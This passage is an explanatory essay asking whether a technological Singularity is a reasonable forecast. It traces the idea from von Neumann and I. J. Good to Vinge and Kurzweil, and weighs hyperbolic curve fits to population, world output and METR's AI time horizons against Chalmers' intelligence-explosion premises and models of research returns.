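# Is a technological Singularity a reasonable forecast, and would social disruption signal its approach?

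## What does "the Singularity" mean?

The technological Singularity is a predicted transition in which self-improving machine intelligence makes technological change too fast for people to follow or foresee. The idea took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, when a few mathematicians wondered where ever-faster technical progress would lead, and it reached a wide public in the 1990s and 2000s. Some writers meant a long acceleration of technology in general, some meant a point past which nobody can forecast, and others meant a chain reaction in which machines design better machines. Whether a Singularity is a reasonable forecast depends a good deal on which of these someone is forecasting.

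### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The term goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever-faster progress of technology and of changes in how people live. The acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. Close to an essential singularity, the function settles on no value, not even an infinite one. Both men knew this, but nobody can now tell how literally they meant the term.

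Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, which does not mention thinking machines. Just before it, he reports von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. In his own Fortune article, *Can We Survive Technology*, von Neumann had traced a maturing crisis to technology outgrowing the environment in which it had to develop. His concern does not seem to have been machines cleverer than people.

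That idea has a separate origin. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, records that Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a runaway in 1959. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), a philosopher's examination of the idea, takes Good's widely cited 1965 version as the basic argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and people would not need to invent anything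 after the first ultraintelligent machine.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that designed computers better than any engineer but wrote poor novels would not meet the definition, yet it could still start the loop. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, but declined to guess what principles they would use.

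Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made the limits of prediction central to the idea. Chalmers dates Vinge's first use of the word to a 1983 opinion article, but the influential text came a decade later. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, defined the event by its cause, the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and allowed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge compared the event to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would open a similar gap, and our old models of the world would then be useless. Vinge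 thought writers of "hard" science fiction had already run into this problem as an opaque wall across the future. Vinge (1993) was blunter in the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the version for a NASA symposium, predicting superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word and changed its meaning again. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, forecast that before the middle of the century technology would grow so steeply that the curve would look vertical, and that people would by then have merged with their machines. *Reinventing humanity* (2006), published in The Futurist a few months later, describes the Singularity as a period of change so fast and far-reaching that it alters human life irreversibly. The forecast date, around 2045, rests largely on trends in computer hardware,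 according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil expects a rupture in history from the viewpoint of "unenhanced" people, while enhanced people would presumably keep up with the change.

### Three claims under one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted ideas of the Singularity into three schools, a division that still works well. The first claims that technology speeds up its own development, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The second claims that once minds smarter than ours exist, they will make the future stranger than we can foresee. The third predicts a runaway, Good's loop, in which intelligence produces technology that then improves intelligence.

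Each meaning has a modest and a strong form. In the strong form, acceleration means that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive, and unpredictability means that nobody can know anything about the world after superhuman intelligence. For the runaway, Yudkowsky borrows a condition from nuclear physics, that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggered only 0.9 of another, the first improvement would lead to about ten in total, including itself, and the process would die out even though machines were improving machines at every step.

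Yudkowsky points out that the modest forms of these claims support one another, but the strong forms contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecaster is then predicting a period that is unpredictable under the strong unpredictability claim, and is also assuming that chips will keep improving at their old pace when the runaway should have changed it.

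Any of the three can hold without the others. The conversation between Ulam and von Neumann is a clear example of acceleration alone. Vinge remarked that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. The long past also looks like acceleration alone, since ordinary human brains brought about every speed-up in it. Nick Bostrom, in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, describes a history of distinct growth modes, each much faster than the one before, but places little weight on the pattern as a forecast.

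The future could become unpredictable without runaway progress. If engineers built a single machine far cleverer than any person, but it could not improve its own design or was never allowed to try, its plans might baffle everyone while technology in general advanced no faster than before. Yudkowsky illustrates this unpredictability with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where it would move, a person would have to play at its level. But someone who could not predict its moves could still have sensibly bet that it would beat an amateur. The claim that nothing about such a future can be predicted therefore looks too strong, because physical law and whatever people know of the machines' aims would still rule out some outcomes.

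A runaway could follow decades of flat progress, if one missing idea had held up the field and somebody then found it. It could also end somewhere foreseeable, with the machines quickly reaching the limits of the available hardware and stopping about where their builders had expected. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop that runs on better software alone, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs automated chip production as well. The last has the longest delays because it requires building factories.

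All this matters for evidence. A chart of ever-cheaper computing supports acceleration and leaves the runaway open. Public bewilderment is poor evidence for either.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", and most people also describe the Singularity as exponential. Strictly, exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes equally long. Output doubles in about 35 years at 2% a year, and in about 2.6 years at 30%. Both curves rise forever, and neither has a special point at which growth runs away. Kurzweil writes of a "knee" at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, but its position depends on the scale of the axes, and a graph zoomed in on the early years shows a knee there too.

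Hyperbolic growth differs from exponential growth because its percentage rate rises as the quantity gets bigger. In the simplest case, the rate is proportional to the quantity, so something twice as large grows at twice the rate and takes half as long to double. If the first doubling takes 64 years, the next takes 32, then 16, 8, 4 and so on, and infinitely many doublings would take 128 years in total. Exponential growth obeys dx/dt = gx, with g constant. The simplest hyperbolic growth obeys dx/dt = kx², whose solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)). As the time t approaches T, which is called the finite-time singularity, the denominator approaches zero and x goes to infinity.

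The table follows such a quantity from a starting size of 1, beside an exponential that starts at the same growth rate.

| Years passed | Hyperbolic: size | Hyperbolic: yearly growth rate at that moment | Exponential: size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8% | 1 |
| 64 | 2 | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| 96 | 4 | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| 112 | 8 | 6.3% | 2.4 |
| 120 | 16 | 12.5% | 2.6 |
| 124 | 32 | 25% | 2.6 |
| 127 | 128 | 100% | 2.7 |

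For the first three quarters of the span, an observer would see ordinary growth of one to three per cent a year. Nearly all the growth comes at the end. After twenty doublings, the quantity is a million times its original size and about an hour remains.

One version of the runaway argument has exactly this form. Suppose it takes two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling, they work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and says the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put the idea forward in 1985. He distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since being faster is not the same as being smarter. Vinge had asked whether a dog's mind, run at very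 high speed for a thousand years, would produce any human insight.

No real quantity reaches infinity. Chalmers notes that relativity and quantum mechanics would stop the doublings, and a finite supply of energy would stop them too. The formula would probably fail long before those limits, when the designers had to wait for an experiment to finish or a power station to be built. So T is the date by which the formula must have stopped describing the world. The mathematics doesn't determine what happens instead, which might be a high plateau, a return to steady growth or a collapse.

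The word's two main promoters accept this. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained the name as an analogy with a place where some regularity breaks down or the rules change, and said nothing need become infinite. Kurzweil wrote in the epilogue of his 2005 book that no measurable attribute would reach an infinite level. When the writer Kevin Kelly criticised the book's use of exponential curves, Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that the metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outsider can hardly see. Yudkowsky classes Kurzweil under acceleration, but this reply puts him at least partly in the unpredictability camp. Chalmers treats infinite speed and intelligence as only the "very strict" sense of the word. His loose sense is rapid change with unpredictable consequences, and his core sense is Good's explosion, whether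 or not anything becomes infinite.

### Definitions that can fail

A forecast that human life will be "irreversibly altered" is so vague that it is hard to prove wrong. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad says a proper singularity hypothesis has three parts: a named quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will produce a discontinuity in human history.

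Economists can define the Singularity in terms of economic growth. William Nordhaus describes an economic singularity as a sharp rise in growth as computers and software replace labour. He sets the threshold at growth above 20% a year, which doubles output in just under four years. Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI, uses the term "explosive growth" for world output growing by 30% a year or more. A stricter test is a doubling of world output within a single year. All three thresholds are far above the world economy's growth in recent decades, which has been roughly 3% a year, enough to double output about every 23 years.

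Good's definition instead tests ability, requiring AI that outdoes people at all intellectual work. AI could meet that definition while growth stayed low, if laws or slow construction kept it from doing much. Growth could also pass 20% while people were still better at a few intellectual tasks. A forecaster who says "Singularity by 2040" should say which test they are using.

Intermediate disruption is large social and economic upheaval that technology causes without reaching any of these thresholds. For example, whole occupations might shrink, and schools and courts might struggle to cope, while output kept growing at a few per cent a year. Vinge expected machines to take over higher and higher-level jobs as the Singularity approached, so this kind of upheaval could be an early stage of one, but it could also happen without a Singularity ever following.

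Good was a statistician, and statistics has a method for weighing such signs. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that new data could change his mind. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it is. Suppose a wave of layoffs has a 60% chance of occurring if a Singularity is near and a 50% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, which should raise a 10% belief in a near Singularity to only about 12%. A ratio of ten would raise it to just over 50%.

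## Can a date be read off a growth curve?

A hyperbolic formula reaches infinity at a particular date, T, so one might try to date a Singularity by fitting a hyperbola to past figures and reading off T. People have tried this with population, world output and the abilities of AI systems, and several of their dates have already passed.

### The population formula of 1960

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in Science entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They took 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted this formula to them:

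N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people, t is the year, and T is 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that his paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way.

Among most animals, crowding slows growth because each has less to eat. The theory behind von Foerster and his colleagues' formula was that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. The fit made the growth rate almost exactly proportional to N, which gives the simplest kind of hyperbola, where each doubling takes half the time left before T. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula, population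 should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

For three decades the real population was a little larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby titled a follow-up in Science "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The formula's figure passed the real population in the mid-1990s, and by 2020 it was more than three times the true number.

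Checking growth rates would have exposed the problem much sooner. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula required more than 2% from 1977 onwards. Because the population had started out above the formula's curve, its size still seemed to fit for almost twenty years after the formula had stopped working.

Population growth slowed because birth rates fell. For most of history, more people meant more inventors, better inventions meant more food, and more food meant that more children survived, so population growth accelerated. But as people grew richer and healthier, they began to have fewer children, first in a few countries and then in most of the world. Output kept growing, but the extra output went into higher incomes instead of larger populations. Faktoje (2024), an Albanian fact-checking outlet, also attributes the slowdown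 since the 1960s mainly to falling birth rates.

Von Foerster may not have been surprised. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads von Foerster's paper as tongue-in-cheek and argues that its real subject was how a society might regulate itself. The paper did propose a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just over two children. In most of the world, average family size has since fallen a long way towards that figure without such a mechanism.

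The date had also looked stable because the same growth pattern had held for a long time. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the same formula and the population evidence of his own day, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The margin of 5.5 years measures how precisely the data determine T if the formula is right. Neither the margin nor the earlier calculations account for the chance that the formula will stop applying, which is what happened.

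### World output: one curve or several jumps?

World output might be a better quantity to fit, since it kept growing when the link to population broke. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. At the core of the model, the growth rate is proportional to y^B, where y is output. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, output reaches infinity at a finite date, and a B of one gives the simplest hyperbola. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46% and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

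Earlier fits treated history as a smooth curve with errors scattered around it. Roodman's main innovation is to add a random shock at every moment, with growth continuing from wherever the shock leaves the economy. An epidemic that delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years would therefore delay everything that came after it. Because the shocks are random, the model gives a range of possible futures. Starting from actual output in 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of them, with a standard error of eight years. The chance that it never does is about 10⁻⁶⁹. Nobody should be that sure of anything in economics, and all these probabilities assume the model is true.

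The median moves to 2041 or 2060 if Roodman changes which years go into the data. If the data stop in 2000, the median is 2031, so adding the next nineteen years moved it sixteen years later, to 2047. It moved because growth was slower than the model implies. Leaving the shocks aside, B = 0.55 and a pole in 2047 imply growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and 9% in 2026, while the world economy has been growing at roughly 3%. Roodman reports the same weakness: since 1960, each observation has landed lower in the model's predicted range than the one before. Slow growth can't refute the model outright, because it counts as bad luck and the date just moves later, but bad luck is a less plausible explanation after sixty years.

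Fits to other series do worse. Roodman's fit to population gives a median explosion date of 2175. In his fit to income per person, the median simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE.

Roodman still thinks the exercise deserves attention, for reasons of theory as much as data. If output is reinvested in everything that produces more output, including new ideas, a standard economic model normally produces accelerating growth. It produces steady growth only if the economist assumes it. Yet income per person in the United States has risen at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and economists have no equally simple explanation for that. This steady growth could be a pause of a century or two in a longer acceleration. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and when he adds a natural resource that production uses up, the simulated economy shoots upwards and then collapses. He takes the pole, the date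 at which the curve goes to infinity, as a sign that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, in either direction.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson instead divides much the same past into a few eras of steady growth, with jumps between them. In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years. The industrial doubling time is 6.3 years, but the transition to industry is so gradual that the world economy as a whole was still doubling only about every fifteen years. This version differs from the data by 1.7% on average, while the best single hyperbola differs by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004.

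That comparison is less decisive than it looks. Hanson's simpler version, a sum of four exponentials, has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has about three, and adding adjustable numbers nearly always improves the fit. The early figures are also very rough. Roodman uses an uncertainty index of 75% either way for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE, and both his series and Hanson's reconstruct ancient output largely from population and assumptions about bare subsistence. A fit within 2% of these figures is therefore better evidence that a curve matches the estimates than that it matches actual output.

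The choice matters a great deal for dating, though. If Hanson is right, growth within an era is constant, and the present curve isn't heading towards any pole. A forecaster can only assume that the next jump will resemble earlier ones. Hanson tried this, and the simpler version of his model puts the next jump in 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier era sets the pattern. His preferred version gives 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000, or 2072 if the growth of animal brains counts as an era. After the jump, the economy would double every week or two, though in the abstract of a later version Hanson writes only that the data "weakly suggests" this. When he used only data up to 1900, his simpler version gave 35-fold growth for the twentieth century, very near the actual 37-fold. His preferred version gave only 22-fold, mainly because it put the changeover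 to industry forty years too late. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

### A Tuesday in 2034

In February 2026 a half-joking blog post applied the same method to AI. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the amount of AI output that a dollar buys
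- the gap between major model releases
- the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour on arXiv, where researchers post their work
- the share of computer code that GitHub's Copilot assistant writes

For each one, Pedersen tried many possible dates for the pole and checked how closely a hyperbola with that date matched the data.

Only the count of papers had a best-fitting date for the pole, a Tuesday in 2034. For the other four measures, the fit kept improving as the pole moved further into the future. Over a few years, a hyperbola with a very distant pole is almost a straight line, so a straight line fit these four at least as well as any curve bending towards infinity. Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates, and called the result a "social singularity".

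The conclusion about machines doesn't follow. Pedersen took logarithms of the output per dollar before fitting it. If a dollar buys 10 units one year, then 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 4. These form a straight line although the quantity grows tenfold every year, so a straight line in that series means exponential improvement. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, and the best models in the data already score about 90%, so that series has to flatten however capable the models become. The Copilot series has only two points, and a hyperbola with two adjustable numbers can be fitted exactly to any two points.

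Pedersen flipped the series of gaps between releases so that shorter gaps count as higher values. If this was a simple subtraction, a straight line means that the gaps are shrinking steadily towards zero. The number of releases per year is one divided by the gap in years, so it would be rising along a hyperbola and would reach infinity on the day the gap reached zero. The same trend can therefore look linear or hyperbolic, depending on whether someone plots the gap or the release rate.

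The number of papers can rise because the field is growing or because a word has come into fashion. Pedersen also searched five series and kept the only one that gave a date. He lists several of these problems in the post and admits that without the paper count there would be no date.

### Fitting the length of tasks

A more serious attempt used data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR times human professionals on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which each AI system has a 50% chance of success. This length is the system's time horizon. For GPT-4 it was about four minutes (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling times for the horizon as 196 days over 2019–2025, but 131 days since 2023.

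Doublings that get shorter are what a hyperbola would produce. After the release of GPT-5 in 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, claimed to have found one. Its formula was H = A/(T − t)^q, where H is the horizon and a larger q makes the final rise less sudden. The reported error was a third of the exponential's even with q = 1, and it shrank as q increased. The date depended heavily on q:

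| q | Date of the pole |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The post's author was amused that the third date is two days after von Foerster's. The author preferred values of q up to 3, by analogy with physics, and all three dates for those values have passed.

A reader, gjm, then looked at the code and found that it fitted the two curves differently. It fitted the hyperbola by minimising errors in the horizons themselves, but the exponential by minimising errors in their logarithms. The first method depends mostly on the latest and largest horizons, because a miss of an hour there outweighs any miss on a horizon of a few seconds. The second gives a 20% miss the same weight at any horizon. Either method is reasonable, but the post scored both curves by the first standard, which only the hyperbola had been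 fitted to meet. When gjm fitted both in the same way, the error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. Fitting both to the logarithms left the hyperbola much further behind. The author checked, agreed completely, and put a correction at the top of the post.

This reversal removes the evidence for a pole, but it doesn't show that growth will stay exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, fitted four curves, including accelerating ones and one that levels off, and all four matched the data about equally well. Under exponential growth, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033. Under one of the accelerating curves, it would do so between mid-2028 and early 2032, and under the levelling curve it almost never would. The reanalysis also tried a formula with a pole, starting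 from a range of plausible dates for it. The data hardly changed that range, so any singularity date from that exercise would have come from the analyst's own assumption.

A stricter test is to hide the later data and see which curve predicts it best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight curves, including a hyperbola, on four measures of AI ability. On three of the four, including the logarithm of METR's horizon, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a single straight line predicted best. So AI progress did speed up, but the data look more like one of Hanson's jumps than a steady acceleration towards infinity. Several other accelerating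 curves predicted almost as well, so this conclusion is tentative.

Whether a growth curve bends towards a pole can also depend on the unit used to measure ability. Nguyen and Fithian compared how long each of METR's tasks takes humans with how hard AI systems found it. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. But hours of human work are only one possible unit, and a different one would stretch some parts of the curve and squeeze others.

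### Kurzweil's trend and the S-curve

Kurzweil used a different method to reach his date of about 2045. He plotted the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, from the electromechanical calculators of about 1900 to modern chips, and extended the trend. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project at Stanford, describes the argument this way: the record closely matches an exponential, and this match is supposed to justify forecasts for the rest of the century. But an exponential does not reach infinity at any finite date, so Kurzweil had to choose a level of computing power to mark the Singularity. He chose the level at which a year's new machines would have about a billion times the power of all human brains today.

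The exact threshold has a limited effect on the predicted date. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times lower brings the date forward by only ten years. The step from hardware to consequences is weaker, because the trend measures calculations per dollar and the Singularity is supposed to be a change in human life.

Kurzweil also made a claim about progress in general, which the historian Michael Bess summarises in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book. In this summary, the achievements of the twentieth century would take only twenty years at the pace of the year 2000. Because the pace was rising, the same amount of progress would be made again in fourteen years, and then again in seven. If each step keeps taking half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps fit before 2028. But if the pace of progress doubles every ten years, which is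 exponential growth, the steps take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and there is no such end date. The fourteen and seven are rounded, and two rounded numbers aren't enough to tell which pattern progress is following.

The physicist Theodore Modis makes the best-known objection, that exponential growth in the real world is always the early part of an S-curve. In the logistic, the usual S-curve, a quantity x grows at a rate of r(1 − x/L), where L is its ceiling. While x is tiny, the curve is practically exponential. The percentage growth rate falls as x rises, while absolute growth peaks at half the ceiling and then fades out. *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011) places Kurzweil's "knee" no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling, where a pure exponential would already be 15% above the S-curve. Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* estimates that if the knee is at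 that point, only about one more order of magnitude of growth is left.

The general point is sound, since nothing physical grows forever. The calculation is much weaker, because the knee moves with the scale of the graph and so can't be used to tell how near a ceiling is. Modis's forecast has had mixed results. He noted that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, and nobody would claim that 2025 had that many. But Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reports that his alternative, an S-curve fitted to lists of milestones from thirteen sources, put the peak of technological change around 1990. That is hard to reconcile with METR's horizons, which have been doubling in under five months. Computing hardware doesn't fit neatly either, since the Santa Fe Institute paper *Superexponential Long-term Trends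 in Information Technology* finds that its performance has improved faster than exponentially over long enough periods.

Fitting an S-curve is no safer than fitting a hyperbola. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But the two fits had minimised different kinds of error, the same mismatch that skewed the LessWrong post's result in the opposite direction. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two numbers are therefore not directly comparable, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next major model landed well above their curve. It also describes years of official forecasts that wrongly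 predicted solar power would level off.

S-curves can also follow one another. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the air speed record, which kept climbing as jets replaced propellers and ramjets replaced turbojets, until nobody wanted to pay for the next step. Kurzweil expects computing to keep finding successors. Ge and colleagues likewise treat AI progress as one S-curve for basic models multiplied by another for reasoning, and in their model exponential growth continues only while new breakthroughs keep arriving. Whether they will keep arriving depends on research and can't be inferred from the curve's past shape.

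The date at which a fitted growth curve goes to infinity tells us only that growth must depart from the curve by then. Von Foerster's formula was right in this narrow sense, since population growth did depart from its curve because the birth rate changed. The growth rates the formula predicts are more useful than its date because they can be proved wrong decades earlier, as they were from 1977. A date is credible only if there is good reason to think that every link in the feedback loop behind the curve will hold until then. For AI, the link to examine is whether, and by how much, better systems speed up the development of still better ones.

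## Can AI research speed itself up without limit?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion describes a mechanism, so it doesn't rely on a growth curve. In 2010 Chalmers restated it as three premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Three premises

The first premise is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards. The third is that this AI will soon lead to superintelligence, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The first step may take centuries and each of the others decades. Every premise also assumes that no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle stops the builders from using their abilities. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines, won't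 want to continue or will stop others from continuing.

Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. The second premise depends on the method that produces the first human-level AI. Some methods lead no further. For example, copying a human brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. But engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's AI comes from learning algorithms, so this premise looks safer now than in 2010.

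The third premise is the hardest to defend. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, infinitely many generations add only about 21% in total, even though each generation still designs a more intelligent one.

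As evidence, Chalmers cites Turing, whose design ability was perhaps only somewhat above average but who helped to produce the computer, while the average person produced nothing comparable. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of the field, when all the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability differ.

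The first reply seems right to me as a matter of logic, whatever one thinks of the conclusion.

The second objection weakens the argument less, because Chalmers also gives a version that doesn't use the concept of intelligence. It requires only one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a link from that ability to others that people care about, such as science. That link is an extra assumption, which may hold for some abilities and not for others.

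Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each fixed gain in Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, so linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in odds. Chalmers, on the other side of the debate, concedes that an argument that works on one scale of intelligence can fail on its logarithm.

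Thorstad's remaining objections are about the burden of proof, physical limits, bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of research. *Rebooting the singularity*, an academic defence of the hypothesis, distinguishes a weak version from a strong one and argues that such objections have much less force against the weak version. Their force against any version depends on quantities that researchers can at least try to measure.

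### Effort against difficulty

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first and each later catch takes longer. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping chips improving at the same pace took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

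Models of an intelligence explosion normally include this effect. The standard one adapts a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of AI technology, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays constant while A^(−β) shrinks, so growth slows.

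Now suppose AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let A be efficiency. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β.

The table takes λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| β | Each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings | First ten | First twenty |
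|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | takes 0.87 times as long | 2.6 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.0 | takes equally long | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | takes 1.15 times as long | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years |

At β = 0.8 the doubling times add up to about 93 months, at which point the formula goes to infinity. At β = 1.2 there is no explosion, even though AI does all the research and never stops improving. The three cases differ by less than a year over the first three doublings, so an observer with noisy measurements could easily mistake one for another.

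Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or roughly 21 times. The research effort behind those gains rose eighteen-fold, which is only about four doublings. If each doubling of capacity had also doubled research effort, effort would have grown much faster than was needed to sustain that pace. On paper, then, Bloom's best-known case of ideas getting harder to find passes the test for an explosion. In practice, a better chip design can't speed up research until a factory has made the chips.

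Economists also disagree about what it means for ideas to get harder to find. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by 1.5 bushels per acre per year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. Bloom and colleagues would count this as falling productivity, because 1.5 is a smaller percentage of 150 than of 100. Others say that if constant effort brings constant gains, ideas are not getting harder to find. In the model above, constant gains from constant effort mean β = 1, which is exactly the borderline when λ = 1. Both descriptions of the corn record are therefore compatible with steady exponential growth once AI supplies the effort.

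### Estimates of the returns

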